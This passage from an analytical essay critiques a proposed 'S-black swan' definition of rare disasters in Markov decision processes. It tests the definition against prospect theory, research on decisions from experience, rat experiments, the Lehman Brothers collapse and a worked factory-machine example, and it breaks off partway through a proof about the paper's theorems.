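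Their evidence from industry comes from systems with plentiful feedback. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and completes a cycle of deployment and data collection in about two hours. With continual learning, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. A failure that affects one request in 10,000 would occur over 40,000 times a day, and each bad suggestion does little harm. The factory operator's breakdowns are far less frequent and do far more damage.

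Continual learning can even make a learner more likely to forget rare events. To keep up with change, the learner has to give old data less weight, and data about breakdowns is usually old. A learner that uses only the latest 5,000 fast steps will estimate the risk of a breakdown as zero most of the time, however many years the machine has been running. A longer memory would improve this estimate but slow the learner's adjustment to new bearings.

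Behdin and colleagues also consider the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly before release. They reply that a fixed policy degrades as the world changes, and they recommend continuous monitoring with a fallback policy. This answers the objection when performance declines gradually, but monitoring is much less useful when the first sign of failure is the disaster itself.

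### Misperception in a fixed world

Lee and colleagues hypothesize that black swans "can originate from misperceptions of an event's reward and likelihood", even if the environment does not change. They are right that this is possible, because the control program that discards breakdown readings as sensor faults will run an unchanging machine at fast speed however often it breaks.

It is much harder to show that misperception in a stable world explains actual disasters. Lee and colleagues offer three examples, most prominently the bankruptcy of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers. They write that the bank failed within 72 hours without any precursor. In their account, only investors' perception of the bank changed in that time, while its capacity to endure losses, which they say the US government put at 11.7%, stayed constant. Lee repeated these claims in a talk, *A Hypothesis on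 Black Swan in Unchanging Environments* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024).

The detailed accounts of the failure contradict most of this. Ball (2016) explains in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* that Lehman made large losses on real estate in 2007 and 2008. In early 2008 it also relied on more than $200 billion of repos, short-term loans secured by financial assets, which it had to renew continually. It began losing cash in July and August, and the outflow accelerated in the week of September 8. By Friday, September 12, the bank had almost no cash left, and it filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

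Lehman's bankruptcy had many precursors, and the people watching the firm did not treat it as impossible. The U.S. Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) traces these precursors in *September 2008*. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March, most observers regarded Lehman as the next big worry, and a senior Federal Reserve official reported that some institutional investors thought its failure was only a matter of time. In June, Lehman announced its first loss as a public company, and regulators found in a stress test that it lacked the cash to survive a severe run.

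The 11.7% figure is also doubtful. The finance writer Morgan Housel, quoted in Petition's *Bubbles (Short Prognisticators…Nobody Effing Knows)*, gives it as Lehman's Tier 1 capital ratio, a measure of a bank's ability to absorb losses. Lehman's own estimate was about 11.0% when it announced preliminary third-quarter results on September 10 (Lehman Brothers, 2008). A ratio calculated for the end of a quarter does not change over three days in September, whatever happens to the bank. Outsiders also distrusted the asset values behind Lehman's accounts. Lehman reported equity of $28 billion, but Ball subtracts the overvaluation that other financial institutions estimated and gets between −$2 billion and $13 billion.

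Even a correct and constant capital ratio would be no evidence that the environment was stationary, because a bank's capital is part of its state. In a stationary MDP, the rules stay fixed but the state can change, as when the factory machine goes from running to broken.

Lenders' perceptions did matter, though. A contributor to the examiner's report for the bankruptcy court points out in stories.finance's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did* that Lehman had $26 billion of equity supporting $639 billion of assets, so a 4% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out the equity. A firm in that position has to keep renewing its loans, and lenders' beliefs about its solvency can matter more than whether it is solvent. Ball thinks Lehman was probably solvent if its assets are valued at what they would eventually have yielded. But for Lehman's managers, the lenders were part of the environment.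 When lenders lost confidence, the chance of renewing a loan fell, and a model that left their confidence out of the state would have to represent this as a change in the environment's rules.

The hypothesis best fits investment banks' belief that repo lenders who held more than enough collateral would not cut off a borrower in a crisis. That belief proved wrong when lenders cut off Bear Stearns in March 2008, which was a warning before they cut off Lehman in September. Expectations of a rescue may also have misled people. The Federal Reserve saved Bear Stearns with an emergency loan but refused Lehman one, although Ball calculates that Lehman needed about $88 billion and had at least $131 billion of acceptable collateral. According to the World Economic Forum's *Two myths about the 2008 crisis* (2018), investors and policymakers gravely underestimated the risks, while the financial sector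 had been growing more fragile for over a year. Lehman is therefore evidence of misperception in a deteriorating world rather than a static one.

### A drowning and a drop in blood sugar

The second example is the death of Victor Prather on May 4, 1961. Lee and colleagues recount that Prather and another pilot rose to 113,720 feet in a balloon to test space suits, then landed in the ocean as planned. Prather opened his faceplate to breathe fresh air, then slipped into the water while attaching himself to a rescue line. His suit filled with water and he drowned. Lee and colleagues conclude that the planners underestimated the risk of an open faceplate because it seemed a minor detail.

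This case fits the idea of a fixed world better than Lehman does, because water would have entered an open suit on any day. It is weaker evidence of the misperception that Lee and colleagues hypothesize, which involves errors about both how bad an event would be and how likely it is. The people involved probably did not misjudge how bad drowning would be. The planners may have thought the accident impossible or too unlikely to worry about, or they may never have thought of it at all. We cannot tell which from the summary, and we cannot tell from a single death how rare such accidents are.

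The third example is diabetes. Lee and colleagues describe a patient's condition as fairly predictable a few hours ahead, and treat this as a stationary environment in which blood sugar occasionally drops to a dangerous level (hypoglycaemia). But a predictable environment isn't necessarily stationary. If a clock loses a minute a day, its error is predictable even though it keeps changing. Similarly, a patient's response to insulin can change over the years, however well a doctor can forecast the next few hours.

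Lee and colleagues make a stronger case about forecasting models. They warn that a model trained to minimise mean squared error may miss hypoglycaemia if its developers have chosen the wrong input signals. If the typical squared error is 1, in squared millimoles per litre, and one reading in 1,000 falls 3 millimoles per litre below the forecast, those rare readings add only 0.009 to the average. A model can therefore miss them and still score well, even if the patient's body does not change. Doctors know that hypoglycaemia is possible and dangerous, so the error lies in the choice of data and training objective.

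This counts as misperception only in the broad sense that Lee and colleagues define in an appendix, which covers any information lost when an agent turns its observations into an internal picture of the world. A missing sensor, a short memory and a discarded reading all qualify. In that sense the hypothesis is almost certainly true, but it adds little to the observation that ignorance is dangerous. Their theory uses a narrower sense, in which people distort rewards and probabilities in a regular way that two functions can describe. None of the three examples includes a measurement of such a distortion.

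## How people misjudge rare losses

Psychologists have measured how people distort losses and probabilities, mostly with small gambles in laboratories. Lee and colleagues take their two distortion functions from cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). The fitted curves are hard to reconcile with the black swan hypothesis, because they describe people who give rare losses too much weight.

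### From expected utility to prospect theory

If outcome oᵢ of an option has probability pᵢ and utility g(oᵢ), the option's expected utility is

V = Σ pᵢ g(oᵢ).

Lee and colleagues use insurance to illustrate how people misjudge rare losses. A person faces a 1% risk of losing 1,000 and can remove it for a premium of 15. If utility equals money, the expected utility is −10 without insurance and −15 with it, so the person should go without. Lee and colleagues note that most people would pay the premium, and treat this as a departure from rationality.

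Buying the policy can still make sense, because utility need not equal money. If utility is the logarithm of a person's total wealth, each extra unit of money matters less than the one before. Anyone with less than about 1,700 should then buy the policy, because a loss of 1,000 would take most of what they own. But someone with 100,000 should pay at most 10.05, so expected utility does not easily explain why well-off people buy such policies.

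Prospect theory makes two changes. People judge gains and losses from a reference point, usually their present position, instead of judging their final wealth. They also multiply values by decision weights, which can differ from probabilities. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, the value of a gain or loss of size x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss.

The exponent is below 1, so the second thousand lost hurts less than the first. The factor 2.25 makes a loss hurt more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. For a single possible loss with probability p, the decision weight is

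w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

Gains have a curve of the same form, with 0.61 in place of 0.69. The curve for losses raises small probabilities and lowers large ones:

| True probability of the loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.9 |

The word "cumulative" in cumulative prospect theory refers to how it weights gambles with several possible losses. If a person applied the curve to each loss separately, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 would have a weight of 0.040. Ten losses of 991, 992 and so on up to 1,000, each with a 0.1% chance, would have a combined weight of 0.084. The second gamble would seem about twice as bad, although none of its losses exceeds 1,000. The theory avoids this by ranking losses from worst to smallest. The weight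 of each loss is w(probability of a loss at least this bad) minus w(probability of a worse one), so the ten weights add up to 0.040.

Under these functions, the insurance premium has a value of −24.4, and the uninsured risk has a value of 0.040 × (−982), or about −39. The person therefore buys the policy, and would pay up to about 25.5 to remove a risk with an expected cost of 10.

Only the weighting curve leads people to buy the insurance. The value function makes insurance less attractive, because it makes a loss of 1,000 only 40 times as bad as a loss of 15, although it is 67 times as large. So a person buys only if the 1% risk has a weight above about 0.025. Lee and colleagues' example therefore depends on people overweighting rare losses, even though the paper's formal definition of the probability distortion has people underweight them.

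Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble beside a series of sure amounts, and the point where the student's preference switched gave the gamble's cash equivalent. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 like a sure loss of $14, although the expected loss is $4. When the chance of a loss was 10% or less, the students made the cautious choice 80% of the time. They received a flat $25 for taking part, so nobody lost real money, but Tversky and Kahneman argue that real payments make little difference in such experiments.

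### What the curves do to a breakdown

In the machine example, suppose the operator knows the whole table and judges each fast step as a separate gamble. To this operator, the repair bill of 10,000 has a value of about −7,450, and its probability of 0.0001 has a weight of 0.0017, about seventeen times the actual probability. Their product is about −12.9, whereas the true expected loss is 1. In total, a fast step is worth about −11.7 to the operator, and a normal step is worth 1.

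The operator is right to choose normal speed but exaggerates the reason for it. Running fast is better once it earns slightly more than 2 per step, yet this operator would require about 20. This excessive caution costs money but prevents breakdowns.

The value of −7,450 does not show that the operator perceives the loss of 10,000 as smaller than it is, which is half of the definition of an S-black swan, because the comparison depends on the unit of currency. With these parameters, losses above about 861 units have a value smaller than their size, and losses below that have a larger one. If the factory keeps its accounts in thousands, the same repair costs 10 and has a value of about −17, so it seems larger than it is. We can infer only ratios of values from people's choices, and these ratios are the same in either unit. The repair hurts about 7,450 times as much as earning one of the original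 units pleases. Anyone who claims that a person underestimates a loss therefore has to say what that person compares it with.

The probability half fails more clearly, because an S-black swan requires the decision-maker to treat a possible event as impossible. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting functions are strictly increasing from w(0) = 0, so they give every possible loss a weight above zero. Their fitted curve gives a rare loss a weight well above its probability.

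They warn that very small probabilities "can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether", and they claim a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. The rarest outcome in their experiment had a probability of 1%, a hundred times that of a breakdown, so the weight of 0.0017 is an extrapolation. The theory also does not predict which people will neglect a rare loss or when.

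### Learning the odds from experience

The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study read the probabilities on a screen, but a machine operator usually has to learn them by running the machine. People who learn probabilities from experience often behave quite differently from people who are told them.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between gambles. Half of the students read a description of each option. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option, and each click drew a random outcome from that option. They could sample for free for as long as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

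One of the six problems offered a sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble's expected loss is 3.2, slightly worse than the sure loss. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled outcomes. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if the samplers gave rare outcomes too little weight. Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap.

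The median student drew only 15 times per problem, counting both buttons, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implies. In the loss problem, all 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also mattered more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half predicted 59%. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the latest few draws.

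Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the gap could explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. Parents can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccination, a rate close to that of the machine's breakdowns. A doctor who has vaccinated 5,000 children has roughly a 70% chance of never having seen such a seizure. In this case, relying on experience happens to lead to the better decision, because the vaccine is worth its small risk.

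However, the outcomes in this experiment were much more likely and much less severe than a rare catastrophe. The rarest outcome had a probability of 2.5%, and the loss of 32 points cost a student 64 cents.

### How much is sampling error

The simplest explanation is that the samplers had different information. If small samples usually contain too few rare events, people can weigh what they saw correctly and still choose as though rare events hardly matter. Fox and Hadar made this objection in 2006, according to Barron and Ursino (2013) in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Barron and Ursino argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error.

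*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) is the largest test of these explanations, covering more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. On its simplest measure, the gap averaged 9.7 percentage points, much less than in the 2004 experiment. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and it almost disappeared when both options were risky. The machine's operator faces the first kind of choice, since normal speed always earns 1. In such choices, the gap was also larger when the rare outcome was rarer.

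Wulff and colleagues conclude that sampling error is the biggest single cause of the gap. People missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials where they decided when to stop sampling. But the gap remained when researchers reduced or removed sampling error, for instance by requiring 100 draws or by making the draws match the true odds. It averaged 14.8 points across these studies, with individual results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Wulff and colleagues also found a gap in trials where a person's sample happened to come within 10% of the true probability.

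It is much less certain whether people underweight the frequencies they have actually seen. Wulff and colleagues list 32 analyses of this question, of which 12 found underweighting and 14 found overweighting. *The reversed description-experience gap* (Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, 2016) found that the gap reversed after controlling for sampling biases. The type of choice may explain part of the conflict. The usual gap is nearly absent in choices between two risky options, and Wulff and colleagues note that Glöckner's group and one other supplied more than half of those choices.

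The dispute matters little at first for an event as rare as a breakdown. Someone who samples fast running 20 times has a 99.8% chance of seeing no breakdown, so they usually have no observed frequency to weigh correctly or incorrectly. The dispute matters more when choosing a remedy. If the small sample is the only problem, showing the operator the true odds should solve it.

Showing people the odds does not seem to be enough to keep them cautious. In experiments where people know the odds and choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, most choose the sure loss at first but come to prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback. An operator who has read the manual could drift towards fast running in the same way, because nearly every fast step goes well.

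A breakdown does not necessarily cure the drift. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* describes a "wavy" reaction to rare events. <br>

This 2025 paper describes experiments in which people, after a rare loss, choose for the next few rounds as if another had become less likely. Their caution peaks 12 to 15 rounds after the loss and then fades. The machine runs for an average of 10,000 fast steps between breakdowns, so an operator who reacted this way would be running it fast again long before the next breakdown.

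Some language models have a similar gap. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared the choices models made when given the odds with those they made when given a history of outcomes. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 differed little between the two, but other models chose much less rationally when given a history. Many did better with 100 past outcomes than with 20.

Learning from experience can therefore lead a person to act as if a possible loss had a probability of zero, which the fitted curves of prospect theory cannot explain. But it doesn't work like the distortion function that Lee and colleagues propose, which turns each true probability into a single perceived one. After 5,000 fast steps, the operators who have seen no breakdown act as if the risk were zero and the others overestimate it, so no single function of the true probability describes both groups. The definition of an S-black swan also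 requires people to misjudge the cost of a repair, and experience doesn't explain why they would.

### Rats and rare extreme losses

Learning from experience does not always lead to neglect. In one experiment, neuroscientists let 20 rats choose among four ports in a chamber. A poke into a port produced either sugar pellets or a time-out during which the rat could earn nothing. The ports combined two schedules of gains with two schedules of losses:

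| Schedule | Common outcomes | Less common outcome (about 10%) | Extreme position (under 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains without a jackpot | 2 or 4 pellets | 5 pellets | 5 pellets |
| Gains with a jackpot | 1 or 3 pellets | 12 pellets | 80 pellets |
| Losses with a ceiling | 6 or 12 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Losses without a ceiling | 3 or 9 seconds | 36 seconds | 240 seconds |

To avoid the 240-second time-out, a rat had to accept longer ordinary time-outs, much as the machine's operator gives up 0.2 per step to avoid breakdowns. Over 41 sessions of about 120 choices each, 13 of the 20 rats (65%) mostly used the two ports that capped losses. The researchers describe their avoidance of the extreme loss as nearly complete, though only about half of the 13 avoided it in more than 90% of their choices. Their pursuit of the jackpot was only partial. After an extreme time-out, rats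 made a small but statistically significant further shift towards the safer ports, whereas a jackpot had no clear effect.

The researchers then fitted versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value and adjusts it after every outcome. Their extended model gives port o the value

V(o) = a × G(o) + b × L(o) + c × J(o) + d × B(o).

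G and L are running estimates of the port's gains and losses. J is 1 if the port can produce a jackpot and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 if it can produce the extreme time-out and 0 otherwise. Ordinary Q-learning sets the weights c and d to zero, but a model with separate weights for the extreme events fitted better for 17 of the 20 rats. For 11 of the 13 avoiders, the best-fitting model left extreme events out of the running estimates and gave ports with the extreme time-out a fixed penalty.

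The design weakens this evidence considerably. Before the test, the researchers identified each rat's two favourite ports and gave them the two schedules that capped losses. A rat that kept using those ports would appear to be avoiding extreme losses, and the model would assign a penalty to the other two ports. The researchers reply that most rats used several ports, but the 13 avoiders mainly alternated between their two original favourites. The shift after an extreme time-out is better evidence, since an existing preference for a port does not explain why behaviour changed at that moment.

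The result is still evidence against the idea that animals always neglect rare losses. It may be consistent with the experiments on people, because many of the people who sampled gambles never saw the rare outcome, while every rat had experienced the extreme events at least four times in training. An operator would need about 40,000 fast steps, on average, to see four breakdowns.

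## The S-black swan: a misperceived state and action

To define misperception formally, Lee and colleagues describe one situation with three MDPs. The true MDP, which they call the ground MDP (GMDP), is the world as it is. The perceived MDP, their human MDP (HMDP), is the same world after the value distortion u has changed every reward and the probability distortion w has changed how often each state-action pair seems to occur. The estimated MDP, their human-estimation MDP (HEMDP), is what the agent infers from data on the perceived world.

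### The perception gap and the estimation gap

The perception gap lies between the true and the perceived MDP. If r† and d†π are the perceived reward and visitation probability, the gap is smaller than ε_r for rewards and ε_d for visits when, for every pair,

|r(s, a) − r†(s, a)| < ε_r and |dπ(s, a) − d†π(s, a)| < ε_d.

The estimation gap is the corresponding difference between the perceived and the estimated MDP.

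Two operators who run the machine fast may both put the chance of a breakdown at zero for different reasons. One perceives everything correctly but has run only 5,000 steps and seen no breakdown. This is an estimation gap, which more steps will close. The other relies on the control program that discards breakdown readings as sensor faults. After a million steps, this operator's estimate matches the perceived world exactly, so the estimation gap is zero, but the perception gap is unchanged.

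S-black swans are meant to be the risks that remain when estimation is perfect. In an earlier version of the work, Lee, Abel and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis in Markov Decision Process via Irrationality*, make the set of these events depend on the true MDP, the perceived MDP and the policy that is optimal in the perceived one. They call such risks non-avoidable, which is true only for as long as the misperception lasts. (The earlier version's name for the event is "spatial black swan", and Lee and colleagues still use it in the abstract of their 2025 conference poster.)

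One of Lee and colleagues' examples does not clearly separate the two gaps. A person chooses between two lotteries that each pay 1,000 with a probability of 99.999%. Otherwise, the first costs 1 and the second costs 1,000. After several trials without a loss, the person treats both as a sure 1,000 and picks between them at random, which leaves a 0.0005% chance of losing 1,000. Lee and colleagues call that loss a black swan, but the mistake comes from having too few trials, and more would correct it. The example also assumes that the person knows the true value of every outcome, so the loss would not meet half of the formal definition.

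### Why w applies to visits

A modeller could apply w to transition probabilities, for instance by lowering the perceived chance that a fast step breaks the machine. Lee and colleagues do this in their case studies, but in their definition they apply w to running totals of visitation probabilities. They explain in the talk that they did so because a state-action pair is their basic unit of event, and because a distorted transition probability implies a distorted state.

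A lemma connects the two approaches. If the perceived transition probabilities for each pair differ from the true ones by a total of at most (1 − γ)²ε_d/γ, then no visitation probability is off by more than ε_d. This bound is very loose. An operator who puts the chance of a breakdown at zero makes a total error of 0.0002, because the probability of "broken" is 0.0001 too low and that of "running" is 0.0001 too high. With γ = 0.99, the lemma's bound on the error in any visitation probability is then 1.98, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The actual error is about 0.0001.

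Lemma 1 in the published paper is about where a distortion of visits could come from. For any w, it claims, there is a function h that replaces each state with some state so that

w(cumulative visitation of (s, a)) = cumulative visitation of (h(s), a).

On this account, a person mistakes state s for state h(s) and records a run as h(s₀), a₀, u(r₀), h(s₁), and so on.

The claim is false for the machine. Under the always-fast policy, the cumulative visitation can only be 0, about 0.0001 or 1, so no choice of h yields the weight of 0.0017 that the fitted prospect-theory curve gives to a breakdown. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that rewards fill the whole interval from −R_max to R_max, which never happens in a finite MDP. They also use the probability w(F(r)), where F(r) is the probability of a reward of r or less, when they need the reward whose cumulative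 probability is w(F(r)). Finally, they conclude that their mapping is one-to-one, but this fails wherever w is flat, and S-black swans exist only there. The lemma might still hold for continuous rewards with a many-to-one mapping, but the proof does not supply one.

Mistaking one state for another doesn't hide the cost, either. Suppose an operator takes a broken machine for a running one, and u turns the repair bill of 10,000 into 7,450, as the fitted value function does. The record then shows a running machine with a repair bill of 7,450 about once in 10,000 steps. An operator who just averages the recorded rewards gets about 0.43 per step at fast speed and 1 at normal speed, and so slows down. The cost disappears from the record only if the reward is lost along with the state, as happens when the control program discards the whole reading.

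### The definition

List the state-action pairs from the least to the most frequently visited, and let K(s, a) be the sum of the visitation probabilities up to and including (s, a). Under Definition 4, the pair is an S-black swan if it meets two conditions:

1. High risk: r(s, a) − u(r(s, a)) < −C.
2. Rare: w(K(s, a)) = w(K(s, a) − dπ(s, a)), yet 0 < dπ(s, a) < ε.

Here C is a large positive constant, ε is a small one, and u and w are the distortions for losses. Under the first condition, the true reward is more than C below the perceived reward, so the loss seems much smaller than it is. The earlier version calls this perception "pessimistic", but it uses the same inequality, which describes an optimistic one. Under the second condition, the pair occurs, but rarely, and including it leaves the distorted total unchanged, so the person perceives the pair as impossible.

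For this, w must have a flat stretch, and Lee and colleagues' rules for w barely allow one. The curve for losses starts at 0, ends at 1, gets steeper up to a point b where w(b) = b, and gets less steep after that. If the slope must strictly increase at first, w rises everywhere and no S-black swan can exist in a finite MDP. If the slope may also stay constant, w can remain at zero for a while before it rises. One curve that qualifies is

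w(p) = 0 for p up to 0.001, w(p) = 1 for p from 0.999, and w(p) = 3z² − 2z³ in between, with z = (p − 0.001)/0.998.

Someone with this curve ignores any loss whose cumulative probability is at most one in a thousand. The curve is invented, and the one Tversky and Kahneman fitted has no flat stretch.

Definition 5 covers continuous states and actions. It assumes that every reward belongs to exactly one state-action pair, so that the reward identifies the event. The first condition stays the same, and the second becomes

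w′(F(r)) × Pr(R = r) = 0, yet 0 < Pr(R = r) < ε,

where w′ is the slope of w and R is the reward at a random moment under the policy.

### The machine's S-black swan

With C = 2,000, ε = 0.001, the fitted value function for u and the invented curve for w, the repair bill satisfies the first condition, because −10,000 − (−7,450) = −2,550.

| Policy | State-action pair | r − u(r) | Share of time | S-black swan? |
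|---|---|---|---|---|
| always fast | (running, fast) | 0.03 | 0.9999 | No |
| always fast | (broken, repair) | −2,550 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| always normal | (running, normal) | 0 | 1 | No |
| always normal | (broken, repair) | −2,550 | 0 | No |

The S-black swan is the pair (broken, repair), where the loss occurs. The pair that leads to it, (running, fast), is common and has a high reward, so it meets neither condition. An operator with a broken machine can only repair it, so anyone who wants to prevent the event has to act on (running, fast), which the definition does not identify.

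The same pair is not an S-black swan under the always-normal policy, because the machine never breaks. An operator who runs fast on one step in 100 has an S-black swan, even though breakdowns are then about 100 times rarer than under the always-fast policy. The definition does not distinguish between running fast occasionally and running fast always.

Whether a model contains an S-black swan also depends on how the modeller divides up the steps. If the repair bill falls on the same step as the breakdown, the model needs no broken state, and the expected reward of a fast step is 1.2 − 0.0001 × 10,000 = 0.2. The only state-action pair that occurs under the always-fast policy is then (running, fast), which is neither rare nor costly. The model therefore has no S-black swan, although the factory pays for just as many repairs.

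### Adding up by frequency or by reward

The order in which probabilities are added matters because w acts on their running totals. Definition 4 adds them from the rarest pair to the most common, while Definition 5 adds them from the worst reward to the best, as prospect theory does for losses. Among the pairs that occur under the "always fast" policy, the repair comes first in either order, so the two definitions agree for the machine.

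The two orderings give different results if the factory also makes 100 kinds of special order, each of which takes up 0.005% of the time and pays a slightly different price. If the state includes the type of order, this adds 100 harmless pairs that are rarer than the repair. When the pairs are sorted by frequency, the running total has already reached 0.005 before the repair is counted. The curve is rising there, so the repair is not an S-black swan. It still comes first when the pairs are sorted by reward, and so still qualifies. Breakdowns are as frequent and as expensive as before, so sorting by reward is clearly better.

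The appendix formula for the perceived value of a policy mixes the two orders. Lee and colleagues rank the rewards and the visitation probabilities separately, then match the lowest reward with the lowest probability, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. Under always fast, the repair has the lowest reward, but normal running has the lowest probability, zero. Taken literally, the formula multiplies the repair bill by zero even when u and w distort nothing, and it values fast running at about 1.2 per step instead of 0.2. The published Definition 4 avoids this mistake by giving each state-action pair one rank for its reward and another for its frequency.

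Lee and colleagues explain that cumulative prospect theory distorts cumulative probabilities so that the distorted probabilities still sum to one. That works if all outcomes are gains or all are losses, but when there are both, the theory uses a separate curve for each, and the weights need not sum to one. If the repair has a weight of zero and fast running gets its weight from Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains, the sum is about 0.994, so the perceived MDP is not quite an MDP.

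### Losses that vary continuously

Suppose repair bills are spread evenly between 9,000 and 11,000. Any exact amount, such as 10,000, then has probability zero. Definition 5 requires this probability to be positive, so none of these bills can be an S-black swan.

The earlier version instead uses the density, the probability per unit of money. A total probability of 0.0001 over a range of 2,000 gives a density of 0.00000005. This is positive, but it becomes 1,000 times larger if the factory keeps its accounts in thousands, so ε would have to change with the currency unit.

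Proposition 2 in the published paper comes closer to a workable test. Let R_bs be the size of loss at which the gap between true and perceived reward is exactly C. With the fitted value function and C = 2,000, R_bs is about 8,370, and every larger loss meets the first condition. The proposition then states that a pair whose reward r lies between −R_max and −R_bs is an S-black swan if

r − u(r) < −C, w(F(r)) = 0 and 0 < F(r) < ε.

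Because F(r) is the probability of a range of outcomes, it can be positive even if each exact bill has probability zero, so all the bills between 9,000 and 11,000 now qualify. But the test is too broad. Suppose the operator of the original machine could replace a broken motor with a refurbished one for 9,000 but never does. F(−9,000) is still about 0.0001, because the bills of 10,000 count towards it. Proposition 2, unlike Definition 4, would therefore classify the purchase as an S-black swan even though it never happens. Requiring some probability at or near r would fix this.

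### Safe perception

Lee and colleagues call a person's perception safe if the distortions leave no S-black swans. Many pairs of distortions are safe, because ruling out either of the two conditions is enough. Perception is safe if u never makes a loss look smaller by more than C, or if w has no flat stretch. In the talk, they give a different condition for w, 0 < w(p) < ε for every p, but no curve can satisfy it because w(1) must be 1.

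Safe perception can be inaccurate, and it doesn't prevent disasters. An operator who knows exactly what a repair costs but thinks the machine can't break has safe perception in this sense, yet will run the machine fast and pay for the breakdowns. An operator with Tversky and Kahneman's curves also has safe perception, but is cautious enough to avoid breakdowns altogether.

The problem is the high-risk condition, which does not help explain why people run into these events. An S-black swan has zero weight in the perceived MDP, so its perceived cost does not affect any decision. Operators who think a breakdown is impossible will run the machine fast whether they believe a repair costs 100, 7,450 or 10,000.

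A plausible defense of the condition is that someone who grasped the full size of a loss would check more carefully that it really is impossible. This would explain why the two errors occur together, but the model does not include the decision whether to check.

### The constants and the list of states

The analyst chooses C and ε, but Lee and colleagues treat both as given. Raising C from 2,000 to 3,000 removes the machine's S-black swan, and so does lowering ε to 0.00005. Keeping the accounts in thousands also removes it, because u then makes the repair look more expensive than it is and no positive C satisfies the definition. Comparing the perceived ratio of two losses with their true ratio would avoid this dependence on the unit of account.

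The definition also assumes that the list of states is known. Alignment Forum's *black swans* gives, as one meaning of the term, an event that a model does not account for and that makes the model break down when it occurs. In Remark 2, Lee and colleagues add a missing state with zero probability, but this does not bring such events under the definition because they also give the state its true reward. The gap between true and perceived reward is then zero, so the high-risk condition fails however terrible the event is. The analyst could assign the state a milder reward instead, but the choice would be arbitrary because a person who has never thought of an event has no opinion about how bad it would be.

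Hindsight, the last of Taleb's three attributes, is also missing. In their earlier version, Lee and colleagues include it in the informal description but build the formal definition from the other two, reasoning that hindsight concerns what happens after the event. The choice of criteria affects which events count as black swans. Lee and colleagues put the Covid-19 pandemic first in the list of black swans in their talk, but Taleb rejected that label for it, as Vermeulen notes in *The black swan paradox* (2025).

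## What the theorems on misperception prove

Lee and colleagues use five theorems to try to show that misperception leads to bad decisions, which the definition of an S-black swan does not show by itself. Theorems 1 to 3 are about when distorted perception changes the best policy. Theorem 4 compares a policy's perceived value with its true value, and Theorem 5 is about how soon an agent will encounter an S-black swan. Theorem 3 is sound, but Theorem 2 leaves out an assumption it needs, and the formulas in Theorems 4 and 5 do not support the conclusions that Lee and colleagues draw from them. The numerical checks and corrected formulas below are not from their paper.

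In the first three theorems, u distorts rewards and w distorts transition probabilities instead of visitation probabilities. The agent makes T decisions and adds up the rewards.

### A single decision

Theorem 1 proves that when T = 1, the best policy in the true MDP is also the best policy in the distorted one. With one decision, the agent never uses a transition probability, so an action's value is its reward r(s, a). Since u never decreases, the action with the highest reward also has the highest perceived reward.

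This is nearly right, but the theorem needs u to be strictly increasing, and Lee and colleagues' rules allow u to be flat. For example, a person may feel every loss up to 5,000 as twice its size and every larger loss as 10,000. That person cannot tell a sure loss of 6,000 from a sure loss of 9,000 and may choose either.

The theorem does not support the suggestion Lee and colleagues make in their talk, that a short decision horizon may reduce the impact of human irrationality, because the absence of chance is the reason the person is protected. Buying insurance is a single decision. So was every choice between gambles in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, and people's choices there still departed from expected value. The insurance problem has two steps only because the model treats the loss as a separate state reached after the decision.

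The same is true of the machine if the repair bill falls on the same step as the breakdown. A fast step then has an average reward of 0.2. An operator who applies u to that average will choose normal speed, which has a reward of 1. An operator who considers the two possible outcomes separately and dismisses the bad one will compare 1.2 with 1 and choose fast speed. Both operators make a single decision, but Theorem 1 covers only the first, whose reward is a fixed number.

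### Two states and a missing assumption

Under Theorem 2, the true and perceived best policies also agree over any number of steps if the MDP has only two states. The machine has two states, so misperception should not change which policy its operator considers best.

The proof works backwards from the last step. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let D be the advantage of being in state 1 rather than state 2 on the next step. For two actions a and b,

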